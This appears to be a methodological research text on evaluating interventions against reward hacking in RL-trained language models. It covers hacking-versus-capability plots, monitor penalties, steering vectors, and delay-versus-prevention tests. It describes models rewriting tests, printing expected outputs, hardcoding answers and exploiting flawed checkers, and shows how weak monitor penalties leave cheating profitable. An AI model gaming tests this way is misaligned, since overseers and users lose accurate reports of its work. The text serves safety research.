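Research on forgetting has used matched comparisons more than research on hacking has. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning damages a model's existing abilities less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, with dozens of hyperparameter settings for each method. They then compared each method's best results at equal performance on the new task, using six general benchmarks to measure forgetting.

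Scores on those benchmarks hardly changed as the model improved at its new task with reinforcement learning, but they fell with supervised fine-tuning, most steeply in mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that supervised training on the model's own outputs caused considerably more forgetting than reinforcement learning for a similar gain. Smaller learning rates reduced the forgetting, but the model then didn't reach the same performance, even with more training.

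Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that supervised fine-tuning has to cause this much forgetting. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on tool use with different learning rates and batch sizes, averaging over three seeds. The setting that scored best on the new task caused severe forgetting. Another, with a lower learning rate and smaller batches, scored 1.03 percentage points lower but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier performance. The tool-use test has only 97 tasks, so 1.03 points is one task per seed on average. Choosing the highest-scoring setting would therefore have made the method look far more destructive, in return for a gain that could easily be noise.

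Joshi and colleagues also repeated the comparison with reinforcement learning for Llama-3.1-8B, in the case where earlier work had found the strongest forgetting. A better-tuned supervised run matched the performance of reinforcement learning with essentially no loss of other abilities. Smaller batches may partly explain this, because they allow more updates per pass through the data, which makes up for the smaller learning rate.

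This doesn't overturn every result in *RL's Razor*, which compared many settings per method and covered other tasks. Joshi and colleagues also found that a training method based on the model's own outputs was less sensitive to its settings than ordinary supervised fine-tuning. But their results make it hard to treat severe forgetting as a fixed property of supervised training. They propose choosing the settings for each method that give the highest sum of gain and retention, or the largest gain within a fixed limit on forgetting. Where the test sets were large enough, they chose settings on one part of the data and reported results on another.

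Comparisons of hacking have the same weakness if researchers tune the intervention but leave the unmitigated run at its default settings. In *Wrong the Same Way*, lowering the learning rate alone kept the share of hacks from rising, at practically the same reward. An unmitigated run with a different learning rate might reach 20% task performance with less hacking than the default run ever shows at that level. E(P) should therefore come from the best of several unmitigated settings, tuned as carefully as the intervention, just as a sweep of intervention strengths gives the intervention more than one chance.

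## Plotting hacking against capability

Running each method with several settings and seeds produces too many results to compare in pairs. A scatter plot of task performance against hack rate shows all the results together and makes it easy to see which methods lower hacking only by reducing learning. But on any such plot, a model that learned nothing would fall among the best results.

### Building the plot

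We put the hack rate on the horizontal axis and task performance on the vertical axis, so the best models are at the top left. Each trained model gets its own point, so an intervention tested at five strengths with ten seeds has fifty points, ideally with a different shade for each strength. The starting model, the unmitigated runs and the no-loophole runs belong on the same plot.

Task performance should come from tests with the loophole closed, as before, so that hacks and solutions don't compete for the same responses.

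Model A dominates model B if A hacks no more than B, solves at least as many tasks, and either hacks less or solves more. The frontier consists of the models that no other model dominates. A developer who cares only about these two measures has no reason to choose a model outside the frontier.

Being on the frontier is weak evidence that an intervention works. Qwen3-4B almost never hacks before training, so a run with a learning rate of zero would stay on the frontier unless some other model hacked just as rarely and solved more tasks. We need to compare the intervention with every model a developer could get without it, including the starting model and every earlier checkpoint of the unmitigated run.

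A developer can also mix two models without any new training. Sending half of all requests to each model gives a hack rate and task performance that are the averages of the two, and changing the split gives any other point on the straight line between them. An intervention that ends up on or below such a line does no better than randomly assigning requests to the two models.

### Moving along the frontier and shifting it

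A run traces a path across the plot as training continues. The invented unmitigated run from the previous section starts at 12% of tasks solved and no hacking, rises to 26% solved and 20% hacking, then falls to 14% solved and 88% hacking. The upper left edge of this path is E(P), the best trade-off that early stopping can achieve.

Researchers also draw curves through the end points of several runs, each trained with a different strength of the same intervention. These curves can look much like the path of one run, but they show how results change with the strength of the intervention rather than with training time.

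Suppose a weak version of an intervention ends with 26% solved and 20% hacking, a stronger version with 20% solved and 3% hacking, and a very strong version with 12% solved and no hacking, and that all three points lie on the path of the unmitigated run. Strengthening the intervention then only gives us tradeoffs we could already get by stopping the unmitigated run early. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern with KL penalties, where the gold scores all followed one curve.

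If the three settings instead end at 27% of tasks solved with 12% hacking, 26% with 3%, and 22% with 1%, the intervention has shifted the frontier. At 3% hacking, for example, the model solves 20% of tasks with early stopping and 26% with the intervention. With only one point per method, we can't tell a shift of the frontier from a movement along it if one method gives less hacking and the other gives more tasks solved.

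### Comparing one setting per method

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, compared two penalties at the same weights, and the better one changed with the weight. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with a prompt that permits shortcuts, such as printing the expected outputs of the examples. The reward is

R − λψ

where R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests, ψ is a monitor's suspicion score between 0 and 1, and λ is the weight of the penalty. One monitor reads the model's internal activity while it writes the code. The other, a self-report probe, runs the model again on a question about whether it answered truthfully and reads the activity there.

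The table shows results for the training set on which three weights were tested, with 16 seeds per penalty. Cheating is measured as a share of the solutions that pass the visible tests. Correct solutions are honest ones that also pass the hidden tests, and they are measured as a share of all attempts.

| Weight λ | Cheating, activity monitor | Cheating, self-report | Correct, activity monitor | Correct, self-report |
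|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 81.6% | 81.6% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 52.5% | 5.8% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 38.8% | 13.8% | 12.8% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 4.4% | 15.6% | 17.8% |

The self-report penalty dominates at a weight of 0.5, and the activity monitor dominates at a weight of 1. At 10, the activity monitor has less cheating but also fewer correct solutions, so neither dominates. Someone who tested only one weight could have reported any of these three results, depending on the weight they chose.

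The same weight λ can also penalize hacks differently under the two monitors. If one monitor scores a typical hack at 0.9 and the other scores it at 0.6, the penalty at the same λ is 1.5 times as large with the first. It is therefore better to compare the two methods' whole curves than their results at equal λ.

The reward formula explains why the weight λ has to be fairly high. A shortcut that passes the tests and gets the full suspicion score earns 1 − λ, while an honest failure with a suspicion score of zero earns 0. If λ is below 1, even a shortcut that the monitor detects with certainty earns more than an honest failure.

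Jiang and colleagues pooled these results over evaluations between steps 20 and 120, so the figures don't show where training ended up. The choice of steps made a large difference at a weight of 1. When they trained some of the runs for longer, the cheating rate between steps 260 and 360 was 0.0% with the activity monitor and 50.9% with the self-report penalty.

Unequal tuning creates a similar problem. Suppose a researcher tries ten equally good settings of a new method and compares the best result with that of a single default setting of an older method. If each result has a standard error of 3 percentage points, chance alone will make the best of the ten look about 4.6 points better than it really is.

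### Runs that either hack or don't

Averaging over seeds can produce a point on the plot that doesn't resemble any of the trained models. When Wong and colleagues trained without a monitor on a set of easier problems, hacking took over in six of the ten runs. Suppose each of those six runs ends with 90% hacking and 10% of tasks solved, and each of the other four with no hacking and 24% solved. The average is 54% hacking and about 16% solved, but none of the ten runs ended near that point.

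Now suppose a penalty reduces the number of hacking runs from six to three without changing anything else. The average moves to 27% hacking and about 20% solved. With several penalty strengths, the averages would form a line, even though every individual run is at one end or the other. The penalty only changes how likely a run is to hack, but from the averages we could wrongly conclude that it gradually makes models hack less.

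*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) describes a similar split between repeated training runs in its hardest setting. About 40% of the runs clustered around a success rate of 0.09 and 60% around 0.80, so the paper does not summarize them with the mean and standard deviation. It reports the interquartile mean instead, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. But that was 0.56, which, like the mean, falls between the two clusters. With ten seeds, the evidence for two separate clusters was not very strong (p = 0.07 on one test).

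*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) handles such cases better by plotting the share of runs that succeed separately from the average performance of the successful runs. For hacking, we can plot each seed as its own point and label each intervention strength with the share of runs that hacked. The average performance of the runs that didn't hack is harder to interpret, because an intervention can change which seeds are in that group.

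Wong and colleagues report the share of runs that hack only in the coding environment. They report average hack rates in the medical and biography environments, where models learn to hack more gradually. This is sensible because an average is informative when most runs are close to it.

### Advantage Modification

Wu and Tang tested their method, Advantage Modification, on two small models in a coding environment adapted from the one with the run_tests() loophole. The method looks for signs of shortcut-taking in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes while processing text.

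The "shortcut" direction is the average difference between the hidden states for the two sentences in each of 60 pairs. The sentences have nothing to do with programming. In one pair, the first sentence describes someone who closes support tickets without fixing anything because the metric counts closed tickets, and the second describes someone who fixes the underlying problem because that is the goal. On 20 other pairs of this kind, the shortcut sentence always scored higher along this direction.

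During training, every rollout gets a shortcut score. The method converts it to z, the number of standard deviations by which the score exceeds the average for the same problem. Rollouts with a below-average score keep their reward r. For the others, Wu and Tang tried two penalties with a strength α:

additive: r′ = r − αz

multiplicative: r′ = r(1 − α / (1 + e^(−z)))

Both apply before GRPO calculates the advantages.

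These formulas help explain why the strength matters so much. Suppose all the hacks in a group of 16 rollouts have the same shortcut score, and all the honest attempts share a lower one. A successful hack earns 3.5 points before the penalty, and an honest attempt that compiles but fails earns 0.5. The table shows what a hack earns after the penalty.

| Hacks in the group | z | Additive, α = 1 | Additive, α = 2 | Multiplicative, α = 1 | Multiplicative, α = 2 |
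|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.37 | −4.25 | 0.07 | −3.36 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0.94 | −1.62 |
| 12 | 0.58 | 2.92 | 2.35 | 1.26 | −0.98 |

A lone hack stands out, and every version penalizes it heavily. When half of the group hacks, each hack stands out less, and only the multiplicative penalty with α = 2 makes it worth less than an honest failure. The second case matters because the models in these experiments tried to rewrite the tests in a large fraction of rollouts from the start.

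The sweep fits this calculation. Neither penalty had much effect at strengths up to 1. Phi-4-mini's hack rate under the multiplicative penalty fell from 84.0% to 24.9% between α = 1 and α = 2, and changed little at higher strengths. With the additive penalty, the model solved the most problems at α = 2 and fewer at α = 5. Wu and Tang attribute this to the additive penalty's fixed size, which increasingly affects honest attempts with a small reward. The multiplicative penalty reduces reward most for the rollouts that earned the most.

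Their main comparison uses α = 2 for both versions. It also includes an alternative that removes the shortcut direction from the hidden states while the model writes its rollouts. The table gives hack rates with the loophole open and the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) with it closed. The last column is for models trained without a loophole.

| Model and method | Hack rate | LeetCode | MBPP | LeetCode, no loophole in training |
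|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, no intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 48.2% | 15.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, direction removed | 72.3% | 6.1% | 49.0% | 12.6% |
| Phi-4-mini, additive | 64.8% | 4.2% | 48.6% | 12.7% |
| Phi-4-mini, multiplicative | 24.9% | 12.0% | 51.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, no intervention | 78.9% | 1.9% | 40.2% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, direction removed | 53.4% | 3.0% | 40.4% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, additive | 47.8% | 3.0% | 40.0% | 6.4% |
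| Llama-3.2-3B, multiplicative | 15.1% | 5.1% | 41.8% | 6.8% |

For both models, the multiplicative version dominates every other run with the loophole open. On Phi-4-mini, neither of the other two methods dominates the other, because removing the direction results in more hacking but also more solved problems.

The last column confirms that the multiplicative version hardly affects either model's learning when there is no loophole. This is the best evidence that it doesn't work by holding learning back. The result is surprising because, with α = 2, the formula removes the entire reward, or more, from any correct solution with an above-average shortcut score.

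The other two methods may slightly reduce capability. With each of them, Phi-4-mini's score on HumanEval fell from 68.2% to 65.2%, a drop of about five of the 164 problems. Wu and Tang regard all the differences between runs without a loophole as sampling noise, but they put that noise at two or three problems at most.

The strength of 2 was chosen from the sweep on Phi-4-mini, and the main comparison reuses the 24.9% from that sweep, so this result may be slightly flattering. The result for Llama-3.2-3B is more convincing because the same strength was used there without being chosen again. The alternative method had no such sweep, although it could have been tested with only part of the direction removed, or with more than its full component subtracted. The paper also reports only one hack rate per method, with no spread across seeds.

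The MBPP column shows the problem with an insensitive measure of capability. MBPP consists of short Python exercises, and Phi-4-mini's scores on it stay between 48.2% and 51.0% while its LeetCode score varies tenfold. If we plotted hack rates against MBPP scores, all the points would have almost the same MBPP score, so every method would seem to preserve the model's ability equally well. A test on which every model scores close to 100% has the same problem.

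### Interventions in the number game

In their number game, Khalifa and colleagues compared several interventions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning it on the example solutions, 1.2% of which were hacks. Two of the interventions were prompts. The milder one told the model to leave the test file alone and use legitimate arithmetic. The stricter one also forbade any other trick and warned that attempting one would invalidate the solution. Another intervention reduced the reward for a hack from 1 to 1 − p, with p at 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. Finally, they removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data, then ran the same reinforcement learning without a penalty.

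| Intervention | Hack rate | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85–96% | At most 4–15% |
| Stricter prompt | Below 20% | 0% |
| Milder prompt | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Penalties of 0.25 to 0.75 | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Hacks removed from fine-tuning data | Near 0% | About 78% |

The range in the first row depends on whether the model samples its answers or always picks the most likely next token. The limits on true reward follow from the hack rates, since a response can't both hack and solve the task.

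The stricter prompt is at the very bottom of the plot. The model almost never hacked before reinforcement learning, so if it could solve even a few problems at that stage, it dominated the trained model.

Removing the hacks from the fine-tuning data gave the highest true reward and almost no hacking, so it dominates both prompts. It also dominates the penalties, unless one of them ended with even less hacking. But this model, unlike the others, had seen no examples of the hack before reinforcement learning, so it should have its own symbol on the plot, next to its own starting model. A developer whose model has already learned to hack would have to go back to fine-tuning to use this option.

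The penalties are harder to place relative to the milder prompt. Larger penalties suppressed hacking more, but Khalifa and colleagues give the final values only in a chart. If the penalties ended with higher true reward but slightly more hacking than the milder prompt, both would be on the frontier once we set aside the filtered data.

The penalties worked even though the largest still gives a hack 0.25 points and an honest failure none. In a group of 8 rollouts with 2 correct solutions, 4 hacks and 2 failures, a hack's advantage is 0.33 at p = 0.25, so training still reinforces it. The advantage falls to zero at p = 0.50 and to −0.33 at p = 0.75. But if the group has no correct solutions, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty, so a hack has the same advantage whatever the value of p.

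These penalties therefore depend on the model already being able to solve many of its tasks. This probably partly explains why Jiang and colleagues got different results, with cheating still common at weights of 0.5 and 1. Their problems were harder for the model, and some of their training problems had visible tests that no honest solution could pass. Khalifa and colleagues could also detect every hack exactly by checking whether the model had changed the files.

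The study also tested inoculation prompting, which tells the model about the loophole during training and invites the model to use it. The model hacked almost every time with that instruction and almost never once it was removed. The same weights therefore give points at opposite ends of the plot, so each point needs a label showing which prompt was used in the test. True reward fell early in training and recovered only partly.

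### Hacking against the size of an intervention

Some methods change a model's behavior without training it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) adjusted the hidden states of Qwen3.5-27B while it worked as a coding agent. Such an intervention can't slow learning, but it can make the model worse at its tasks, so hacking still needs to be plotted against capability.

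The hack rate and solve rate come from separate versions of the same 30 problems. The hack rate uses tasks from ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification and an honest solution can't pass. The solve rate uses the original problems with correct tests. This keeps hacks and solutions from competing for the same responses. Each setting had two attempts per problem, or 60 in total.

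Each method moves the hidden state h along some direction v. Addition always moves it by the same amount s, so h becomes h + sv. Capping reduces the state's component along v to a threshold τ whenever it exceeds τ. A floor raises the component to a minimum whenever it falls below that minimum. One direction came from the difference between passages where the model hacks and passages where it declines to. Another came from optimizing a vector to make the model say that it will submit an honest attempt, and a third came from passages where the model cites written rules against hacking.

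| Setting | Hack rate | Honest submission | Neither | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27% | 60% | 13% | 75% |
| Hacking direction capped at 0 | 10% | 67% | 23% | 75% |
| Hacking direction capped at −8 | 3% | 72% | 25% | 77% |
| Hacking direction capped at −16 | 0% | 85% | 15% | 73% |
| Optimized vector added, strength 12 | 0% | 88% | 12% | 77% |
| Optimized vector added, strength 16 | 0% | 92% | 8% | 82% |
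| Optimized vector added, strength 20 | 0% | 95% | 5% | 72% |
| Rule-citing direction, floor at 16.5 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 73% |
| Written rules in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 20% | 77% |

Hacking fell from 16 of 60 attempts to none in several settings, which is a large enough drop to be convincing. The solve rates are much less informative. The optimized vector at a strength of 16 appears to dominate every other setting, and Meek and colleagues describe the result as a slight increase in capability, but the 90% confidence intervals overlap, at 72% to 88% with the vector and 65% to 83% without it.

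Across all 21 settings, the solve rates have a standard deviation of about 4.9 percentage points. If every setting had the same true solve rate and attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. Reusing the same problems makes the real noise somewhat smaller, so some true differences may exist, but we can't use these solve rates to rank the settings that eliminated hacking.

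A lower hack rate also doesn't always mean more honest work. With the floor on the rule-citing direction, hacking fell by 17 percentage points and honest submissions fell by 2, while the share of attempts in neither category rose from 13% to 32%. In some of these, the model never submitted an answer. A plot with only hacking and solving on its axes would not show this increase.

The settings of the different methods aren't comparable, since a cap at −8 and an added vector of strength 16 use different scales. Meek and colleagues therefore measured the size of each intervention in common units. If it moves the hidden state by c along v at some token, the size of the push is

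|c| √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

where Σ is the covariance of the model's hidden states without steering. A push of a given length counts as larger in a direction where the states normally vary little. They averaged this over all tokens, including those a cap leaves alone, and plotted the hack rate and the solve rate against it in two separate charts.

Charts like these show how strong an intervention has to be and where more strength stops helping. With the hacking direction, hacking had already reached 0% at a cap of −12, so a cap of −16 could not reduce it further. But the size of the push doesn't measure harm, because a small push in one direction can do more damage than a large push in another, just as two policies with the same KL divergence can differ greatly in what they have learned. We still have to plot hacking against solving to find out which setting dominates. The push sizes are also less certain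 than the hack rates, because they come from only five attempts per setting.

Simple addition suppressed hacking about as well as capping, although Meek and colleagues had expected capping to have an advantage because it leaves most of the model's states unchanged. Written rules in the prompt also worked about as well as steering, but most of their benefit disappeared when the researchers added an instruction to ignore any rule that prevented the tests from passing.

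The trade-off was clearer on 309 written requests with flawed scoring rules than on programming tasks. For these requests, they measured damage by counting degenerate answers. They chose the strengths on a separate set of 91 requests and retrained the optimized vector to make the model simply refuse to hack.

| Setting | Hack rate | Degenerate answers |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 42% | 4% |
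| Hacking direction subtracted, strength 24 | 28% | 1% |
| Refusal vector, cap at −15 | 23% | 3% |
| Refusal vector, cap at −25 | 18% | 8% |
| Refusal vector added, strength 24 | 12% | 6% |
| Refusal vector added, strength 28 | 6% | 11% |

Adding the refusal vector at strength 24 produces less hacking and fewer degenerate answers than the cap at −25. Raising the strength to 28 removes 6 points of hacking but adds 5 points of degenerate answers. A single combined score would make the two strengths look equivalent, because the share of answers with neither fault is 82% at strength 24 and 83% at 28. Plotting the two faults separately shows that the stronger setting mostly replaces hacks with degenerate answers.

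## Telling prevention from delay and from missing exploration

A plot of hacking against capability shows where each run ended, but not what more training would have done. Even if a model solves many tasks and rarely hacks, the experiment may have stopped shortly before hacking became common, or the model may never have tried the hack. To rule these out, we need longer runs, more samples from the model, or a version of the model that has already learned the hack.

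### One time scale for both curves

If s(t) and h(t) are again the unmitigated run's task performance and hack rate, an intervention that only slows training by a factor c has the curves

s_I(t) = s(t / c) and h_I(t) = h(t / c)

with the same c in both. We can therefore estimate c from task performance alone and check whether it also predicts the hack rate.

We can try this on the two invented 200-step runs from the comparison at equal task performance. The unmitigated run solved 20% of tasks at step 60, and the run with the intervention reached 20% at step 200, so c is 200/60, or about 3.3. The table compares the intervention run's results with the values we predict by stretching the unmitigated run's curves by c and interpolating between checkpoints.

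| Step with intervention | Matching unmitigated step | Tasks solved, predicted | Tasks solved, actual | Hack rate, predicted | Hack rate, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 18 | 14.4% | 15% | 0.9% | 1% |
| 100 | 30 | 16.0% | 17% | 1.5% | 2% |
| 140 | 42 | 17.6% | 19% | 2.1% | 3% |
| 200 | 60 | 20.0% | 20% | 3.0% | 4% |

A single slowdown factor fits both curves to within 1.4 percentage points, so a slowdown would explain everything seen so far. If that explanation is right, the model should solve 26% of tasks and hack in 20% of its responses at step 333. It should hack in half of its responses at about step 413, so even a 400-step experiment would end just before the onset. If we trained to step 333 and found 26% of tasks solved with only 4% hacking, we could reject the slowdown.

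The test has little power before the predicted onset, because almost any value of c predicts a low hack rate while the unmitigated run hardly hacks. So we have to train for at least c times as long as the latest onset among the unmitigated seeds.

Sometimes rescaling the number of steps by a single factor doesn't make the two runs match, but they still follow the same path on the plot of hacking against task performance. In that case, the intervention slowed training more at some steps than at others, which is only a delay. When the learning-rate schedules differ, we should rescale the sum of the learning rates so far instead of the number of steps.

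### Waiting for a hack and waiting for it to spread

The time to onset includes the wait for the first sampled hack and the time the hack then takes to spread. A lower learning rate slows the spread, but the model still samples the same number of rollouts per step, so the wait for the first hack doesn't necessarily get longer.

A simple model shows how to distinguish a slowdown from a hack that is merely rarer at the start. Suppose the log-odds of hacking rise by k at every step, starting from a hack rate p₀. The hack rate reaches one half after

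ln((1 − p₀) / p₀) / k

steps. With Qwen3-4B's starting rate of 0.09% and an invented k of 0.1, this takes 70 steps. Halving k doubles it to 140. Making the hack ten times rarer raises it only to 93, and the task-performance curve doesn't move at all. A slowdown stretches both curves, while a rarer hack shifts the hacking curve by a fixed number of steps.

Wong and colleagues rewarded the model for each test passed instead of only for passing all of them. The first hack appeared at about the same time as with the usual reward. Hacking then took longer to become common, but this delay was not statistically significant. The first 50 hacks had a lower average advantage, probably because partly correct solutions now also earned some reward. By the end, hacking was about as common as with the usual reward.

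### When some runs never hack

If a run ends at step 400 without hacking, the onset is either later than step 400 or never. Medical researchers call such observations censored, as when a patient is still alive at the end of a trial. Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset for these runs. This doesn't affect the median as long as more than half of the runs hack, but it distorts the mean.

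Suppose we train ten runs with an intervention, each with a different seed. Four begin to hack, at steps 120, 180, 260 and 350. Two others crash at step 200 without having hacked, and the remaining four reach step 400 without hacking. The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard one for such data, estimates the share of runs still free of hacking at each step. At each onset, it multiplies the previous estimate by the fraction of runs that did not begin to hack, counting only those that had neither hacked nor crashed before that step.

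| Step | Runs still observed | Runs that begin to hack | Share still free of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 = 90% |
| 180 | 9 | 1 | 90% × 8/9 = 80% |
| 260 | 6 | 1 | 80% × 5/6 = 67% |
| 350 | 5 | 1 | 67% × 4/5 = 53% |

We estimate that 53% of runs stay free of hacking for 400 steps. The crashed runs count until step 200 and then drop out of the calculation. Treating them as successes would give 60%, and leaving them out entirely would give 50%.

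The median onset is later than step 400. If we entered 400 as the onset for all six runs that didn't hack, the average would be 331. If we ran the same experiment for 800 steps, saw no further hacking, and entered 800 for those six runs, the average would be 571, although the intervention worked no better.

When an intervention only delays hacking, the share of clean runs falls later but ends up as low as without the intervention. If the intervention prevents hacking, the share levels off instead. Seeing the difference requires enough seeds, because the onset of hacking varies a lot between runs. When Deng and colleagues used five real runs to predict the median onset of five others with the same settings, they were off by 24% on average, or 27% excluding the recipe in which hacking probably never took over. A 25% delay is therefore hard to detect with five seeds per method.

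Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of a smaller model, had an average error of 11%. They used it to choose four new orders for the training problems. In real training, hacking began 97% later with these orders than with four ordinary ones, and accuracy before the onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. If the new orders had only slowed learning, that accuracy would not have changed, because the model would have begun to hack at the same point on its learning curve. The higher accuracy is evidence that the orders did more than slow learning, but the gain is small given that the model trained for nearly twice as long before hacking became widespread.

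### Easier training problems

Wong and colleagues ran the most direct published test for delay. They compared their standard training set, on which the starting model's pass@16 was 20%, with two easier sets of the same size, on which it was 38% and 49%. Without a monitor, hacking took over in all ten runs on the standard set and in six of ten on the easiest, where it also began about 70 steps later on average. That average can't fully reflect the four clean runs, which have no onset.

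The easy-data runs were extended from 400 to 800 steps to check whether the easy problems had only delayed hacking. Neither the hack rate nor task performance changed much in any seed. If each of the four clean runs had a 60% chance of starting to hack during the extra 400 steps, as in the first 400, the chance of all four staying clean would be only 2.6%. A simple delay is therefore an unlikely explanation.

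The extension is less convincing if the models could no longer learn much. Wong and colleagues don't state how they set the falling learning rate after step 400, and with a rate near zero the models would have barely changed whatever the data. The difference between six and ten hacking runs is also not conclusive by itself (p = 0.09 on Fisher's exact test), though the later onset supports it. They did not extend any runs on the harder sets because of the cost, so we don't know whether the monitors that looked effective there would have stayed effective.

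Whether easy problems help can depend on when they appear in training. Deng and colleagues found that training on the easiest problems first made hacking start earlier than many other orders did. They suggest this happens because the hard problems come later, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks. An easier training set provides correct solutions throughout training.

### Doses of hacking in the fine-tuning data

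A delay stretches a curve in time but doesn't change the height at which it levels off, so a lasting difference in height is evidence against mere delay. Khalifa and colleagues produced both a delay and a lasting difference in one experiment. They fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 solutions to their number game, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, and then trained them all with the same reinforcement learning.

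| Model | Final hack rate after 5% contamination | Final hack rate after 10% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | About 80% | About 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | About 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | About 40% | 45–52% |

For Llama-3.2-3B, reducing the contamination from 20% to 5% only delayed hacking. If training had stopped early, the results would have shown a large improvement that more training would have erased. For Qwen2.5-3B, the difference in hacking between the two levels lasted until the end of training.

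Khalifa and colleagues report no repeated runs for this experiment. The gap for Qwen2.5-3B is probably too large to be due to chance, but the one for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B could easily be due to chance. We also can't rule out that the curves would have risen again with more training.

### Hacking can stop and start again

Wu and Tang observed the temporary dip in hacking in both of their models, with five seeds each. The models first rewrote the tests with assertions that their own code then failed, so these attempts earned little reward. After the dip, the models used print statements, which can't fail, and hacking became dominant.

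Counting attempted hacks as well as successful ones wouldn't have given a warning during the quiet period, because attempts had become rarer too. The theoretical analysis in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* also allows for such reversals. Whether training replaces correct answers with hacks depends on the current policy, so it can start doing so at a later step even if it didn't earlier.

The quiet period lasted longer when honest solutions earned more reward. Hacking returned sooner as Wu and Tang lowered their limit on correct rollouts from 50 to 10 per update. With easier problems and no limit, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and did not return to hacking during the run, while Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, did. Because hacking returns sooner when there are fewer correct solutions, the easier problems may only have delayed its return in Phi-4-mini. A longer run would be needed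 to find out.

A delay can still be useful if a developer acts during it. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) studied a model that learns a shortcut when answering questions about videos. The researchers resumed training from checkpoints before, during and after the shortcut's onset, adding the same penalty for the same number of steps. Their measure of the shortcut fell to 0.60 when they started before the onset, and to between 0.74 and 0.78 when they started during it. When they started afterwards, it stayed between about 0.78 and 0.88. Part of this difference may be because the earliest checkpoint relied on the shortcut least to begin with.

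### Why training doesn't reinforce an unsampled hack

In GRPO, each sampled response contributes its advantage times the gradient of its log-probability to the update, so a response that the model never samples contributes nothing. A hack that is missing because the model never sampled it therefore may not appear even in a longer run.

A hack's probability can still rise indirectly, because the same weights produce all responses. Some of the models that Wong and colleagues trained learned to hack this way, even though every successful hack was dropped from the update. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* describes a related mechanism, in which probability shifts from correct answers to hacks.

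How often a model already produces a hack helps predict whether training will find it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studied policies trained against language model judges. The researchers could better predict which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit when they knew how often the policy sampled each flaw than when they knew only the judge's accuracy or false-positive rate. They also seeded flaws to test whether this relationship was causal.

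How often a policy hacks before training is a poorer guide to the onset of hacking during training. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues that hacking depends on training dynamics as well as on the reward, and Deng and colleagues cite it for the finding that initial frequency helps predict onset. But in Deng and colleagues' own runs, a policy that hacked more before training could take much longer to reach onset.

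The hack that comes to dominate training may also be rare at first. In a second environment, Deng and colleagues showed the model a few example tests and gave full reward to any code that passed them. Among the rollouts that passed only the examples, genuine but faulty attempts at a solution were fairly common and hardcoded answers were much rarer, yet hardcoding came to dominate training. Measures of exploration should therefore count each type of hack separately.

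### Measuring exploration

**Output entropy.** The entropy of a model's responses to a prompt is

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

summed over all possible responses y. A sharp drop compared with the unmitigated run means that the model's answers have become much less varied. But entropy can't reveal the loss of one rare hack. At a hack rate of 0.09%, the distinction between hacks and all other responses accounts for only about 0.007 nats, which is far too little to notice in the entropy of a long program.

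**Attempted hacks.** We should record the step of the first attempted hack, the total number of attempts and how many earned the reward. If both runs sample a similar number of successful hacks early on, but hacking spreads only in the run without the intervention, missing exploration doesn't explain the difference. If the run with the intervention never samples a successful hack, we haven't tested whether the intervention can stop one from spreading.

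Ruling out rare hacks takes many samples per task. If n independent samples contain no hacks, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. One clean response to each of the 238 held-out LeetCode problems is therefore consistent with a hack rate of up to 1.3%, or almost 1,300 hacks in a training run of 102,400 rollouts. Deng and colleagues took 1,024 samples for each of 992 problems before training, about a million in total. If all of these had been clean, the hack rate could still have been as high as three in a million. At that rate, a full run has a 26% chance of containing at least one hack. These limits apply only to the checkpoint we sample from, since training may change the rate.

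We can also tell the model to look for a flaw in the scoring. If it finds one only when asked, its low hack rate comes from rarely trying, not from a lack of ability.

### What happens when someone asks

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploitable checker and trained Qwen 3 models on them, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Without a prompt that asked for hacks, the models learned to hack only slowly, even when the researchers varied the training settings, the mix of exploits and the number of turns. In one example run, the gap between the rewards from the exploitable and secure checkers grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Some of that gap came from genuine attempts with bugs that the exploitable checker missed.

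They then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13.

| Model after fine-tuning | Exploits found when asked | Exploits used when not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | About 35% | Under 5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | About 35% | About 25% |

GPT-OSS and the Qwen model were equally able to find the new exploits, but GPT-OSS used them at least five times as often without being asked. An intervention tested only on the Qwen model could look excellent because that model rarely hacked anyway. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen's low tendency to use exploits also explains the slow results with reinforcement learning, but did not test this directly.

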